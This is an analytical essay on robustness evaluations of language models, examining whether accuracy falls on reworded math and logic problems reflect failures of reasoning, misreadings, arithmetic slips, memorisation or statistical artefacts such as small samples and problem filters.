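To solve a problem told as a story, a model has to work out what the problem is, a step researchers call formulation, and then solve it. A wrong answer can come from either step, but Roh and colleagues treat failures on their rewrites as evidence about reasoning. They argue that the rewrites keep the original logic, so the failures they isolate are "not due to misunderstanding a completely different task".

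### The missing premise

The argument is that the model has the ability the task requires, because it solved the original. Since the rewrite poses the same task and the model failed it, its reasoning must have broken down when the presentation changed.

Some of their rewrites may not pose the same task, as the low preservation scores suggest. But even if all the rewrites were perfect, the conclusion would follow only if the model understood them. A solver can misread a rewrite that faithfully describes the original task. Suppose a story asks how many different pairs of crystals would be safe to join, and the solver assumes, with no basis in the story, that each crystal can belong to only one pair. It will answer 1 instead of 3, though its reasoning about the problem it imagined may be faultless.

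If a model solves the original problem but fails the story version, the design of these experiments suggests that it misread the story. The original problem is, in effect, the correct formulation of the story, so a model that solves it has shown, at least once, that it can do everything that comes after formulation. The failure is probably in the formulation, since only the story requires that step. This is not proof, because a story could also interfere later, for example by making the model lose track of a condition halfway through its program.

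### Competition problems as scenarios

Cao and colleagues built the ContextMATH benchmark to study formulation. Its problems come from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest with 30 problems a year, and from MATH-500, a selection from the MATH collection. Each AIME problem is rewritten as two scenarios, one that states every condition and one that hides some conditions behind small sub-problems, as with the 25 lights.

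They tested 61 models, 46 open and 15 proprietary. The proprietary models lost an average of 13 percentage points on the scenarios that state every condition and 20 points on those that hide some. GPT-5 did better than most. It solved 90.0% of the original problems from both 2024 and 2025. When the scenarios stated every condition, it solved 83.3% for 2024 and 80.0% for 2025, which is two and three fewer of the 30 problems in each year. When they hid some conditions, it solved 80.0% and 66.7%.

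Cao and colleagues had three experts derive an abstract problem from each scenario. They also gave the scenarios to Gemini and GPT-5, and when these models failed, a reviewer checked whether an ambiguity in the text had caused the failure. This check should have caught some faulty rewrites, but it focused on scenarios that Gemini and GPT-5 found difficult. Other models may have misread ambiguous scenarios that those two happened to interpret as intended.

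The researchers had GPT-5 classify by cause the errors that DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the AIME scenarios. They included only problems that the same model had solved in their original form. GPT-5 attributed about 80% of the errors to formulation and the rest to calculation, logic or other causes, such as an answer that broke off early.

Cao and colleagues' worked example shows how difficult it is to tell a reasoning failure from a misreading. In it, two rectangular platforms lie along a straight track. The Alpha Pad is 107 metres long and 16 wide, and the Echo Deck is 184 metres long and 17 wide. The Alpha Pad's back-right and front-right corners are on the track, so its length runs from back to front. The Echo Deck's front-left and front-right corners are on the track. If its length also runs from back to front, its 17-metre width lies on the track.

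DeepSeek R1 read the scenario this way, and GPT-5 classified the reading as an error because that edge is 184 metres long in the original problem. But the text supports DeepSeek R1's reading at least as well as the intended one. The rewrite seems to be at fault, even though the experts approved it, so the 80% probably includes some errors that were not the solver's.

### Correct formulations and wrong answers

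Cao and colleagues also measured formulation directly. They asked each model to write out only the mathematical problem behind a scenario, and another model, o1-mini, judged whether the result was equivalent to the original problem. Let F mean that the formulation is correct and R that the model's answer to the scenario is correct. They report three measures:

- formulation accuracy, P(F), is the share of formulations that are correct;
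- formulation necessity, P(F | R), is the share of correct answers that come with a correct formulation;
- formulation sufficiency, P(R | F), is the share of correct formulations that come with a correct answer.

GPT-5's averages were 81.4%, 85.6% and 82.7%. Together, these give the share of its failures that came with a correct formulation:

P(F and R) = 0.827 × 0.814 ≈ 0.673

P(R) = 0.673 / 0.856 ≈ 0.786

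P(F and not R) = 0.814 − 0.673 = 0.141

P(F | not R) = 0.141 / (1 − 0.786) ≈ 0.66

By this measure, GPT-5 could state the problem correctly in about two thirds of the cases where it failed. The detailed scores for the four AIME sets give a similar result. They are a useful check because they correspond to whole numbers of problems, while an average of percentages can mislead.

| GPT-5 on 120 AIME scenarios | Correct formulation | Wrong formulation | Total |
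|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 78 | 15 | 93 |
| Failed | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Total | 95 | 25 | 120 |

GPT-5 had formulated the problem correctly in 17 of its 27 failures, or 63%. The table also casts doubt on the claim that correct formulation is a prerequisite for success. GPT-5 solved 82% of the scenarios it formulated correctly, but it also solved 15 of those it formulated wrongly, or 60%. Nobody can reliably solve a problem they have misunderstood, so GPT-5 had probably understood many of those 15 scenarios when it solved them.

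### How both figures can be right

Formulation accounts for 80% of errors in one analysis and only about a third in the other, which seems contradictory. GPT-5 classified the errors of three other models, which could explain part of the gap. But the difference between models cannot explain much of it, because Qwen3-32B appears in both analyses, and its scores on the AIME scenarios imply that about 65% of its failures also came with a correct formulation.

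The choice of problems probably matters more. The 80% covers only problems that the model had solved in their original form, which excludes those that were too hard for it. GPT-5 missed three original problems from each year, and each has two scenario versions, so 12 of the 120 scenarios are based on those problems. Excluding them would have the largest effect if GPT-5 had failed all 12 despite formulating them correctly. Its failures would then fall from 27 to 15, of which 10, or 67%, came with a wrong formulation.

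The formulations and the answers also came from separate attempts. Suppose a model understands a scenario in 60% of its attempts and fails exactly when it misreads it. If a researcher asks for the formulation in a new attempt after a wrong answer, it will still be correct 60% of the time. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model had understood the problem in 60% of its failures. Some of GPT-5's 17 failures with a correct formulation could therefore be misreadings.

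The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. When Cao and colleagues checked them for two Qwen models, they matched people's verdicts in over 90% of cases. An error rate of 10% would mean 12 mistaken verdicts among GPT-5's 120 AIME scenarios, which is more than the 10 GPT-5 failures that came with a formulation judged wrong. The judge also compared each formulation with the original problem, not with the scenario. If a solver correctly copied "below 729" from the drone story, its formulation would be judged wrong because the original allows 729.

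Neither figure is a good estimate of how often models misread the scenarios. Formulation and solving both seem to fail often enough that a wrong answer alone does not show which step failed.

### Simpler word problems

On easier problems, models can struggle more with the arithmetic than with setting up the expression. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the two skills separately in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They asked the models either for the final answer, 10, or only for the expression 12 × (50/60). In another version, letters replaced the numbers and the correct expression was x × (y/60). To test arithmetic alone, they supplied 12 × (50/60) and asked for its value.

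When the models had to answer immediately, they were better at writing expressions than at calculating their values. Letting four of the models write out their working first raised average accuracy by 58.7 points on the arithmetic, but by only 6.7 points on the expressions with letters. Cheng and colleagues suggest that lower scores on reworded problems may therefore come mainly from arithmetic errors.

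This explanation applies less to programming problems, because the computer does the arithmetic. It also seems to apply less to newer models. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of grade-school problems that differed only in names and numbers. Writing a program prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't correct a wrong equation, so if arithmetic caused the failures on the altered versions, programs should have prevented many of them. But the model solved the original and failed the altered version in 31 pairs when it wrote a program, compared with 18 when it reasoned in ordinary language. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the programs helped.

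One of Kutakh's problems shows that a model's formulation can depend on the method it uses to solve the problem. Mike writes to three pen pals, sends each two five-page letters a week and takes six minutes per page. He writes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 pages a week, which takes 3 hours. Claude always answered 3 hours when it reasoned in words or wrote a single program. When it wrote and ran the program one step at a time, it answered 6 hours in all eight attempts at the original version.

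On another problem, all three methods gave about 162 instead of 342. Kutakh concludes that the misunderstanding happened before any reasoning began. This is possible, but an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key could produce the same "error" every time. In the pen-pal problem, at least, the model did not settle on one interpretation before it started to work.

### Two names for the same thing

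Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, separated formulation from solving. A language model translated each problem into formal logic, and a symbolic solver, which applies the rules of logic mechanically, drew the conclusion. When this combination fails on a faithful rewrite, the error must be in the translation.

One study reworded problems from five logic datasets with synonyms, paraphrases and new sentence structures. Human raters scored the rewrites between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the logic, depending on the dataset. When GPT-4 translated the problems into input for a solver, accuracy averaged 87.7% on the originals and 57.5% on the rewrites across six combinations of dataset and solver.

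Li and colleagues trace much of this loss to inconsistent symbols. Suppose a text says that every student has a library card and later calls Ana a pupil. If the translation uses one symbol for "student" and another for "pupil", the solver cannot derive that Ana has a card. Instructions to use consistent symbols, together with examples, made no significant difference. But when GPT-4 had to keep a table of expressions with the same meaning, the gap between originals and rewrites shrank from 30 points to less than 10, with averages of 90.4% and 80.9%.

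This is good evidence that a harmless rewording can cause a formulation error, but the symbolic solver makes such errors more damaging. A model that answers directly can treat "pupil" and "student" as the same without assigning a symbol to either. Because the text never states that they are the same, keeping them apart is arguably the cautious translation. The experiment therefore does not show how often inconsistent names cause failures when a model solves the problem itself.

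### Testing whether the solver understood

A researcher can look for where a model's written working goes wrong. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* does this for 20 failures on word problems reworded as casual speech. In one problem, each DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have already been played 356 and 135 times.

The remaining plays are (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. After the rewording, the model applied the limit to the two DVDs together and answered 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509. According to *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), the model dropped a fact or applied it to the wrong thing in 11 of the 20 failures, and lost track of the final question in 5. In 3 others, the rewrite had changed the meaning. None of the 20 was an arithmetic slip. The rewrites ran sentences together, so people may also have found some of them hard to follow.

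Asking a model to check its own answer is less useful for finding misreadings than for finding calculation errors. In *Discover and Prove* (2026), self-checking cut minor calculation errors in number theory and algebra from 9 to 4, but it did not substantially reduce misunderstandings of combinatorics problems. A model that misreads the problem the same way when checking may find nothing to correct.

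Another control is to restate the task more plainly and see whether the model then answers correctly. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that rephrasing word problems that models had failed, using more familiar sentence structures, led to some correct answers. Models will also get some of these problems right on a second attempt by chance, so a fair comparison has to include a second attempt at the original wording.

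Comprehension questions test understanding more directly. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used them in *Reasoning or Reciting?* when studying familiar tasks with altered rules. For example, they asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. To check whether GPT-4 understood base 9, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. These tasks are not faithful rewrites, because the new rule changes the answer, but the same kind of check would work for a story.

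GPT-4 answered 90.0% of these questions correctly. When told to think step by step, it got 98.2% of the ordinary sums right but only 38.6% of those in base 9. If it misunderstood base 9 in 10% of cases and got all of those sums wrong, that would explain only about 10 points of the 60-point difference.

A model can pass an easy check and still fail to apply the same understanding in a harder task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their checks by intuition. A failure after a passed check also does not show a fixed inability, since GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples.

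A researcher can also give the model the correct formulation alongside the story. The StoryCoder experiments came close to this, and attaching the original text removed Claude 3.5 Haiku's performance loss on the Codeforces stories. If a model still fails when given both texts, misreading is a less likely explanation.

### A task restated and then simplified

Roh and colleagues describe one failure that seems to have happened after the model understood the task. In the scheduling problem mentioned earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly restated the rule that at least one in every three consecutive tasks must reach the threshold, but then wrote a program that raised every task to the threshold.

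This is better evidence of a reasoning failure than a wrong answer alone. However, Claude's restatement closely follows the wording of the prompt, and a model can repeat a condition without working out what it implies. A better check would be to ask a question whose answer depends on the interpretation, such as how many increases the priorities 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0 need if the threshold is 4. The answer is 0, because every three consecutive tasks already include the 4. A model that misread the condition as requiring every task to reach the threshold would answer 16.

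If Claude answered 0 and still wrote the simpler program, it would have understood the task but failed to turn it into an algorithm. Even that would not show that the new setting caused the failure, because for this case Roh and colleagues report only Claude's attempt at the rewrite. Claude might have made the same mistake on the original.

### Whether formulation is itself reasoning

Researchers also disagree about what to call a formulation error. Cheng and colleagues treat formulation as the reasoning part of a word problem and separate it from arithmetic, while Cao and colleagues contrast formulation with reasoning. The same wrong equation would therefore count as a reasoning failure in the first paper but not the second.

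There are good reasons to count a failure to formulate the problem as a reasoning failure. In one of Cao and colleagues' scenarios, a gear may make at most six rotations per minute, and the solver has to deduce that each rotation takes at least 10 seconds by converting a rate into a time and reversing the inequality. Formulation also gets harder as the mathematics does. On scenarios with every condition stated, Qwen3-4B correctly formulated 84.8% of the MATH problems, 74.2% of those from AIME 2024 and 51.7% of those from AIME 2025. Harder problems may simply have more conditions to read, but the drop could also mean that a solver needs some mathematical insight to recognise the problem.

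The two steps are also hard to separate in practice. Qwen3-8B solved 53.9% of the scenarios directly, but only 48.9% when it first wrote a formulation and then worked from that alone. A likely reason is that a model with access to the scenario can reread it and correct its interpretation as it works.

On the other hand, someone who misses a word in an exam question and correctly solves a different problem has not shown poor reasoning. The remedies also differ, since clearer wording or a clarifying question to the user can correct a misreading but won't help a model that cannot find the right algorithm. Roh and colleagues' claim also depends on this distinction, because they present the failures they report as something other than misunderstanding.

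The difficulty remains when people classify errors by hand. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted the errors that Llama 3.3 70B made on 583 MATH problems. They found 185 errors in understanding the problem and 230 in logic, with some problems counted more than once. Their scheme counts ignoring a condition as an error of understanding, but mishandling one can count as an error of logic. Even o1-mini's apparent misreading, when it gave both solutions instead of only the smallest, would probably count as an error of logic, because that category includes choosing the wrong final answer from the candidates found.

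One useful way to distinguish a reasoning failure from a misreading is by how much the text leaves the solver to infer. Working out that there are 25 lights from their 300 pairs takes reasoning, so getting this wrong is a reasoning error. But the salary version of the pair problem states every condition, and formulating it takes little more than careful reading. This is a problem for the isolation argument, because the more closely a rewrite follows the original, the less a formulation error looks like a failure to reason.

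## From a drop in accuracy to a claim about reasoning

Even when a rewrite keeps the meaning and the solver reads it correctly, a drop in accuracy does not show how the solver gets its answers. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues, who devised the kiwi problem, used such drops to support a stronger claim, proposing that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. In their account, a model aligns a question with similar ones from its training data and reproduces their solution steps. They take reasoning to mean using logical steps to reach a goal that is new to the solver.

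To get from lower accuracy to that conclusion, one has to accept several premises:

1. The fall is larger than chance would produce.
2. The researchers did not cause it by selecting problems that models tend to fail.
3. The rewrite is no harder than the original, and the model understood it.
4. The model had not simply memorised the answers to the originals.
5. A solver that reasons would do equally well on both versions.

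Unequal difficulty or a misreading can defeat the argument even if its other premises hold, as the Tower of Hanoi and the ContextMATH scenarios show. The remaining premises need their own tests.

### Small samples and flips

One year's AIME has 30 problems, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-5's 10-point fall on the 2025 ContextMATH scenarios that state every condition therefore means only three fewer correct answers.

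A paired comparison tests whether such a fall in accuracy could be due to chance. The researcher matches each problem with its rewrite and counts only the flips, the pairs in which the model gets one version right and the other wrong. If rewriting makes no difference, a flip is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With three flips, all from right to wrong, the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would then be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%. That takes at least six flips from right to wrong with none the other way, which on a set of 30 problems is a fall of 20 percentage points.

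A much smaller drop in accuracy can be better evidence if it is measured on a larger set of problems. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in ordinary language through the 1,000 pairs of problems in Kutakh's study, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. Eighteen problems went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

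However, the calculation treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, even though they came from only 100 original problems and the same original could appear in several pairs. When Claude wrote and ran its programs one step at a time, it got the pen-pal problem wrong on all eight runs of the original but on only three of the eight altered versions. That one problem therefore accounted for five of the method's 11 flips from wrong to right.

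*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* deals with this by resampling whole problems. It draws 100 of the original problems at random, allowing repeats, keeps every version of each problem drawn, and calculates the fall in accuracy. Repeating this many times gives a range of plausible falls that is not artificially narrow.

How large a drop looks also depends on how it is measured. A fall from 95% to 85% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both 10 points, but the first is 11% of the starting accuracy and the second is 50%. When accuracy is near 100%, counting errors can be more informative. A fall from 98% to 96% is a relative drop of only 2%, but the model makes twice as many errors.

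Flips can also cancel out in the average. Tran reports the effect of swapping easily confused words in science exam questions. Average accuracy barely changed for any of the models tested, but around fifty answers changed for each. The models ranked the answer options by probability instead of sampling text, so random sampling cannot explain those flips.

### Fifty versions of each problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models on these sets. Scores varied widely between sets, with the best and worst about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini and more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B. Most models also did better on the original problems than on the average new set. Scores varied less when only the names changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote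 that one would not expect even this much variation from a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics, but they did not test any schoolchildren.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed these figures in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They first asked how much variation one should expect. If a model has the same probability p of solving every problem, its score on 100 problems has a variance of

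100 × p × (1 − p).

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 17 points, slightly more than the 15 that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

The spread is therefore unsurprising for a solver with an 82% chance on each problem, but this does not mean the solver is consistent. A model that always solved the same 82 templates and always failed the other 18 would have almost the same average, and its score would never vary. For a given average, the formula gives the largest spread that independent successes and failures can produce, so a spread close to it means that the model often solves one version of a template and fails another.

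Ivanova and colleagues attribute this inconsistency mainly to arithmetic errors. In their own test, two of the models made more mistakes in plain addition as the numbers got longer, and they argue that such mistakes are not failures of reasoning. This explains the variation well when the numbers changed, but less well when only the names changed, since the sums stayed the same.

The average fall was less certain than the spread. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the 100 original problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the new versions. The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. It also compared one model from each of seven families and found weak evidence of a general fall.

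That test treats the originals and the new versions as unrelated samples, because Ivanova and colleagues did not have the results for individual problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and could use the pairing. Their statistical model is

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + u,

where V is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, u is the difficulty of the template, and b is the effect of the change. Because the model accounts for differences in difficulty between templates, it can detect smaller effects. For eight of the 20 models, b differed significantly from zero. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one such result by chance, so some of these effects are probably real. But eight out of 20 is far from the general decline that Mirzadeh and colleagues described.

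### Larger numbers

The new versions were also harder in that their numbers tended to be larger. In the original problem behind Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the solver has to find the number of balls, which is 14. The template only allows between 85 and 200 balls and a total between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original problem.

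Ivanova and colleagues used the models' accuracy at addition to estimate how much this matters. With numbers closer to the original, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the template's ranges. This gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9. However, the gap was only 0.8 points for Llama3-8B, and the calculation covers a single template.

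Długosz and colleagues checked all the templates and found a clear shift toward larger numbers. They measured the load in each problem by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, a sum that grows by about 1 for every extra digit. The original toy problem has a load of about 5.1, while a version with 60 blocks, 50 animals, 40 rings and 290 toys has a load of about 7.5.

Once they included this load in the statistical model, the difference between originals and new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused the whole difference in those four. New versions tend to have larger numbers, so the two effects are hard to separate, and a real effect can lose significance because the estimate is less precise.

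The causes also seem to vary between models. Phi-2's accuracy no longer dropped when it wrote programs instead of calculating in words, which suggests that the cause was arithmetic errors. Gemma-2b's no longer dropped when the worked examples listed the given quantities and the target under separate headings, perhaps because the list helped the model keep track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses. If they are even partly right, a phrase such as "lack of reasoning" covers several different weaknesses.

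Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to the problems and found that scores fell and became more variable. In one example, the extra clauses add a third price for a phone call and then a discount that depends on the total. Lower scores are expected, because longer problems have more steps that can go wrong. Greater variability is expected too. If a model answers each of 100 problems correctly with independent probability p, the variance of the number of correct answers is 100 × p × (1 − p), which is 9 when p is 0.9 and 24 when p is 0.6.

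### Changed rankings and shares of variance

Researchers often use benchmarks to rank models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues tested whether small edits, such as typos or extra quotation marks, change the ranking. They ranked six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on each task, before and after the edits. A single kind of edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the order of the six models, although Tran describes it as how often two models change places.

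A change in the order can be small. The paper measures agreement between two rankings by Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of models and d is how many places a model moves. If two neighbours swap places among six models, ρ is 0.94. If the top model drops to fourth and the next three each move up, it is 0.66. When the models answered without worked examples, average correlations were 0.87 to 0.91 after words were split or spaces added around punctuation, and 0.63 to 0.67 after quotation marks or new lines were added around the prompt. Some swaps would also happen by chance between models with nearly equal scores.

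Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in a model's results into two parts. One part comes from differences between problems, because some are always easy and others always hard. The rest comes from differences between versions of the same problem. Their brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between versions.

Suppose a solver always gets 60 of 100 problems right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Variation between versions contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21 = 24%. Another solver always gets 98 problems right and gets each of the other two right in half of the versions. Its total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, variation between versions contributes 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and its score is 51%.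 The second solver looks about twice as brittle, although its answers vary on only two problems instead of 20.

Romanou and colleagues report that edits account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. As the example shows, this does not mean that half of the answers changed. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the variation may be random, and they therefore call their estimate an upper bound.

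The October 2026 version of the paper reports average falls of up to about 21%, compared with 12% in an earlier version. These figures are weak evidence about stories, because the largest falls generally came from damage to the text or characters around it. Paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of the open models by at most 1.2. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, but it ran with minimal reasoning. The multiple-choice tests behind these figures also required the models to answer with just a letter, which gave them little chance to reason in writing. In a separate trial, typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, and still by 2.4 points when it could write out its reasoning.

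### A filter that enlarges the fall

Even a statistically significant drop in accuracy can come from the choice of problems. Suppose a model fails ten of 100 original problems and ten of 100 equally hard rewrites. A researcher then discards 60 rewrites that three other models all solved, and the tested model had solved those 60 too. Its ten failures are now among only 40 rewrites, so its accuracy appears to drop from 90% to 75%, although rewriting had no effect.

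In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had language models write new problems from the 100 GSM8K originals on which GSM-Symbolic is based. The models either invented a question to fit the old solution or changed the scenario and kept the numbers. For example, a plague might become a rumour, with the same calculation and answer. After automatic checks, people reviewed every problem and removed the faulty ones, leaving 685.

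Three reference models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then attempted the new problems. Singh and colleagues reasoned that a problem all three solve may be too easy or too close to the original, so the filter kept such a problem only if its similarity in wording to the original fell within a chosen range. They narrowed the range in steps, and the strictest setting discarded every problem that all three models had solved.

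The paper reports average results for 14 models, counting GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 twice because each ran at two levels of reasoning. The last column of the table is the drop in accuracy multiplied by the number of problems left. This figure is approximate because the paper first averages the results for the versions of each original problem.

| Filter | Problems left | Average fall | Fall as a number of problems |
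|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points | 16 |
| Minimum | 498 | 2.8 points | 14 |
| Minimum to medium | 386 | 3.3 points | 13 |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 points | 12 |
| Medium to maximum | 199 | 5.9 points | 12 |
| Maximum | 111 | 12.0 points | 13 |

The drop in accuracy grows fivefold, but the number of problems it represents hardly changes. The filter mostly removed problems that the tested models could solve, so nearly the same loss is divided by a smaller total.

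In Singh and colleagues' main results, which use the medium setting, accuracy falls by 4.0 points on new scenarios and 1.2 on paraphrases. They describe the filter only for the new scenarios, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Without the filter, new scenarios lower accuracy by 2.3 points, about one point more than paraphrases. The drop on new scenarios is probably not just chance, because it was statistically significant for 11 of the 14 models, while the drop on paraphrases was not significant for any of them.

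The filter also affects the paper's claim that changes compound. GSM-Plus, which changes the numbers or wording of GSM8K problems or adds distractors, lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points. Putting its problems into new scenarios raised the loss to 13.5 points with the medium filter. Without the filter, the loss was 5.0 points, so there is no sign of compounding. Adding new scenarios to GSM-Symbolic did increase the loss without the filter, but only from 2.4 to 4.0 points.

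A strict filter helps build a hard test, but the originals then need the same filter before anyone compares the two. The filter may also concentrate flawed problems, since reference models are more likely to disagree about an unclear question. One of the paper's examples gives two wordings of the same problem. In the first, a shopper has $1,100, buys four items at 25 cents and some at a dollar, and has $11 left, so she bought 1,088 of the dollar items. In the second, which is meant to be harder, she "spent $1100" and ended up with 1% of her money as change. Singh and colleagues present this wording as one that leads models to lose track of a condition, but taken literally it means that all $1,100 went on the items, so a model that answered 1,099 would have followed the text.

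All these results come from earlier models, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform. GSM-Symbolic and its two reanalyses used models from 2024 or earlier. GSM-SEM tested models up to GPT-5.1, *Brittlebench* tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the March 2026 rerun with distractors included Claude Opus 4.6.

### Memorised answers

A real fall in accuracy can come from an inflated score on the original problems. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 80 of 100 problems and has memorised the answers to ten of the others. It will score 90% on the originals and 80% on perfect rewrites. Memorisation is then a rival to faulty reasoning as an explanation, because the model lost only answers it had never reasoned out. The ten-point fall doesn't show how it solves the other 80, and its reasoning on those may be impeccable.

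But a model can also memorise a method along with the kind of wording that goes with it. If it then fails whenever the wording changes, "memorisation" describes more precisely what Mirzadeh and colleagues call pattern matching. They mention leaked test questions as a possible cause of the drops in accuracy, but we cannot tell from an average drop whether a model memorised the answers or a method that it can apply only to familiar wording.

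Comparing new versions with each other helps rule out memorisation, because the model has not seen any of them before. If it solves one version and fails another that differs only in a name, a memorised answer to the original does not easily explain the difference. The spread in accuracy across the 50 versions in GSM-Symbolic is therefore better evidence of dependence on wording than the average drop. This advantage shrinks over time, since the versions are now public and newer models may have trained on them.

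Singh and colleagues found a case of apparent recall in a faulty rewrite. In the original problem, 15 litres of peach drink are four-sixths water and 20 litres of grape drink are two-fifths water. Someone spills 6 litres of the peach drink, which leaves 9 × 2/3 + 20 × 2/5 = 14 litres of water. The rewrite wrongly made the peach drink 60% water, which changed the correct answer to 5.4 + 8 = 13.4. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14, and in its working it multiplied 9 by 2/3. That fraction appeared nowhere in the rewrite, so the model had probably recalled the original.

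They also applied their method to other benchmarks and checked whether accuracy fell more on older ones. The table shows the accuracy of the two models they tested.

| Benchmark | Released | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench-Hard, questions about timetables | 2022 | 100.0% → 95.1% | 99.2% → 94.2% |
| LogicBench | 2024 | 92.8% → 92.3% | 85.0% → 87.6% |
| NLR-BIRD, tables to put into words | 2025 | 95.9% → 98.9% | 95.8% → 98.5% |

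Accuracy fell by about five points on the oldest benchmark and rose on the newest. Memorisation of older material could explain this pattern, but so could differences in the benchmarks' tasks and in how much the rewriting changed. In the original timetable example, the solver has to work out when a person was free to visit a soccer field by ruling out the hours when others saw her elsewhere. In the rewrite, the solver has to give the hours of a restaurant's happy hour and dinner service, which run from 2pm to 10pm, but the answer marked correct is still the original's, 2pm to 8pm. In the NLR-BIRD example, the rewrite changes the question and a column heading but not the rows of the table. A model with no memory of either benchmark could easily do worse on the first kind of rewrite than on the second.

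Długosz and colleagues found a different sign that familiar text may help models. Their standard prompt included eight worked examples in the format commonly used with GSM8K. For five of the eight models with a significant effect, the difference between originals and new versions was no longer significant in any of the four alternative formats, including one that mainly reworded the example solutions. The usual format may have helped these models recall the originals, though Długosz and colleagues concede that the models could also be very sensitive to format.

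### People and equivalent problems

The last premise is that a solver that reasons would do equally well on both versions, but people often don't. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon studied equivalent versions of the Tower of Hanoi, which Hayes and Simon had earlier retold with monsters and globes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite that work as evidence that people who can solve one version of a problem may be unable to solve another with the same structure.

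They also cite research on the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. To test the rule, one must turn over the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Many people choose the 4 instead of the 7, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. The task becomes much easier if the cards represent people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. Most people then correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the underage person.

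The bar version may not be a faithful rewrite of the version with letters and numbers. With the letters and numbers, people check whether a rule is true, while in the bar version they look for who might be breaking a rule that everyone accepts. They can also draw on what they know about drinking laws. Even so, few would conclude from mistakes on the letter version that people cannot reason.

Studdiford and Lupyan compared 142 people with 46 language models on short everyday scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The coffee is not on the stove, so the intended answer is "colder", and 79% of people chose it. When the scenario used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% of people chose "colder".

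People answered 71% of the questions correctly. The model whose answers best matched theirs, gemma-4-12b, scored 61%. It tended to do badly on the same kinds of question, and its results across the categories had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 outscored people, with 90% and 87%, and their errors were less like human ones. Studdiford and Lupyan also gave a second group of people some of the same questions twice. These people tended to repeat their mistakes, so inattention alone does not explain the errors.

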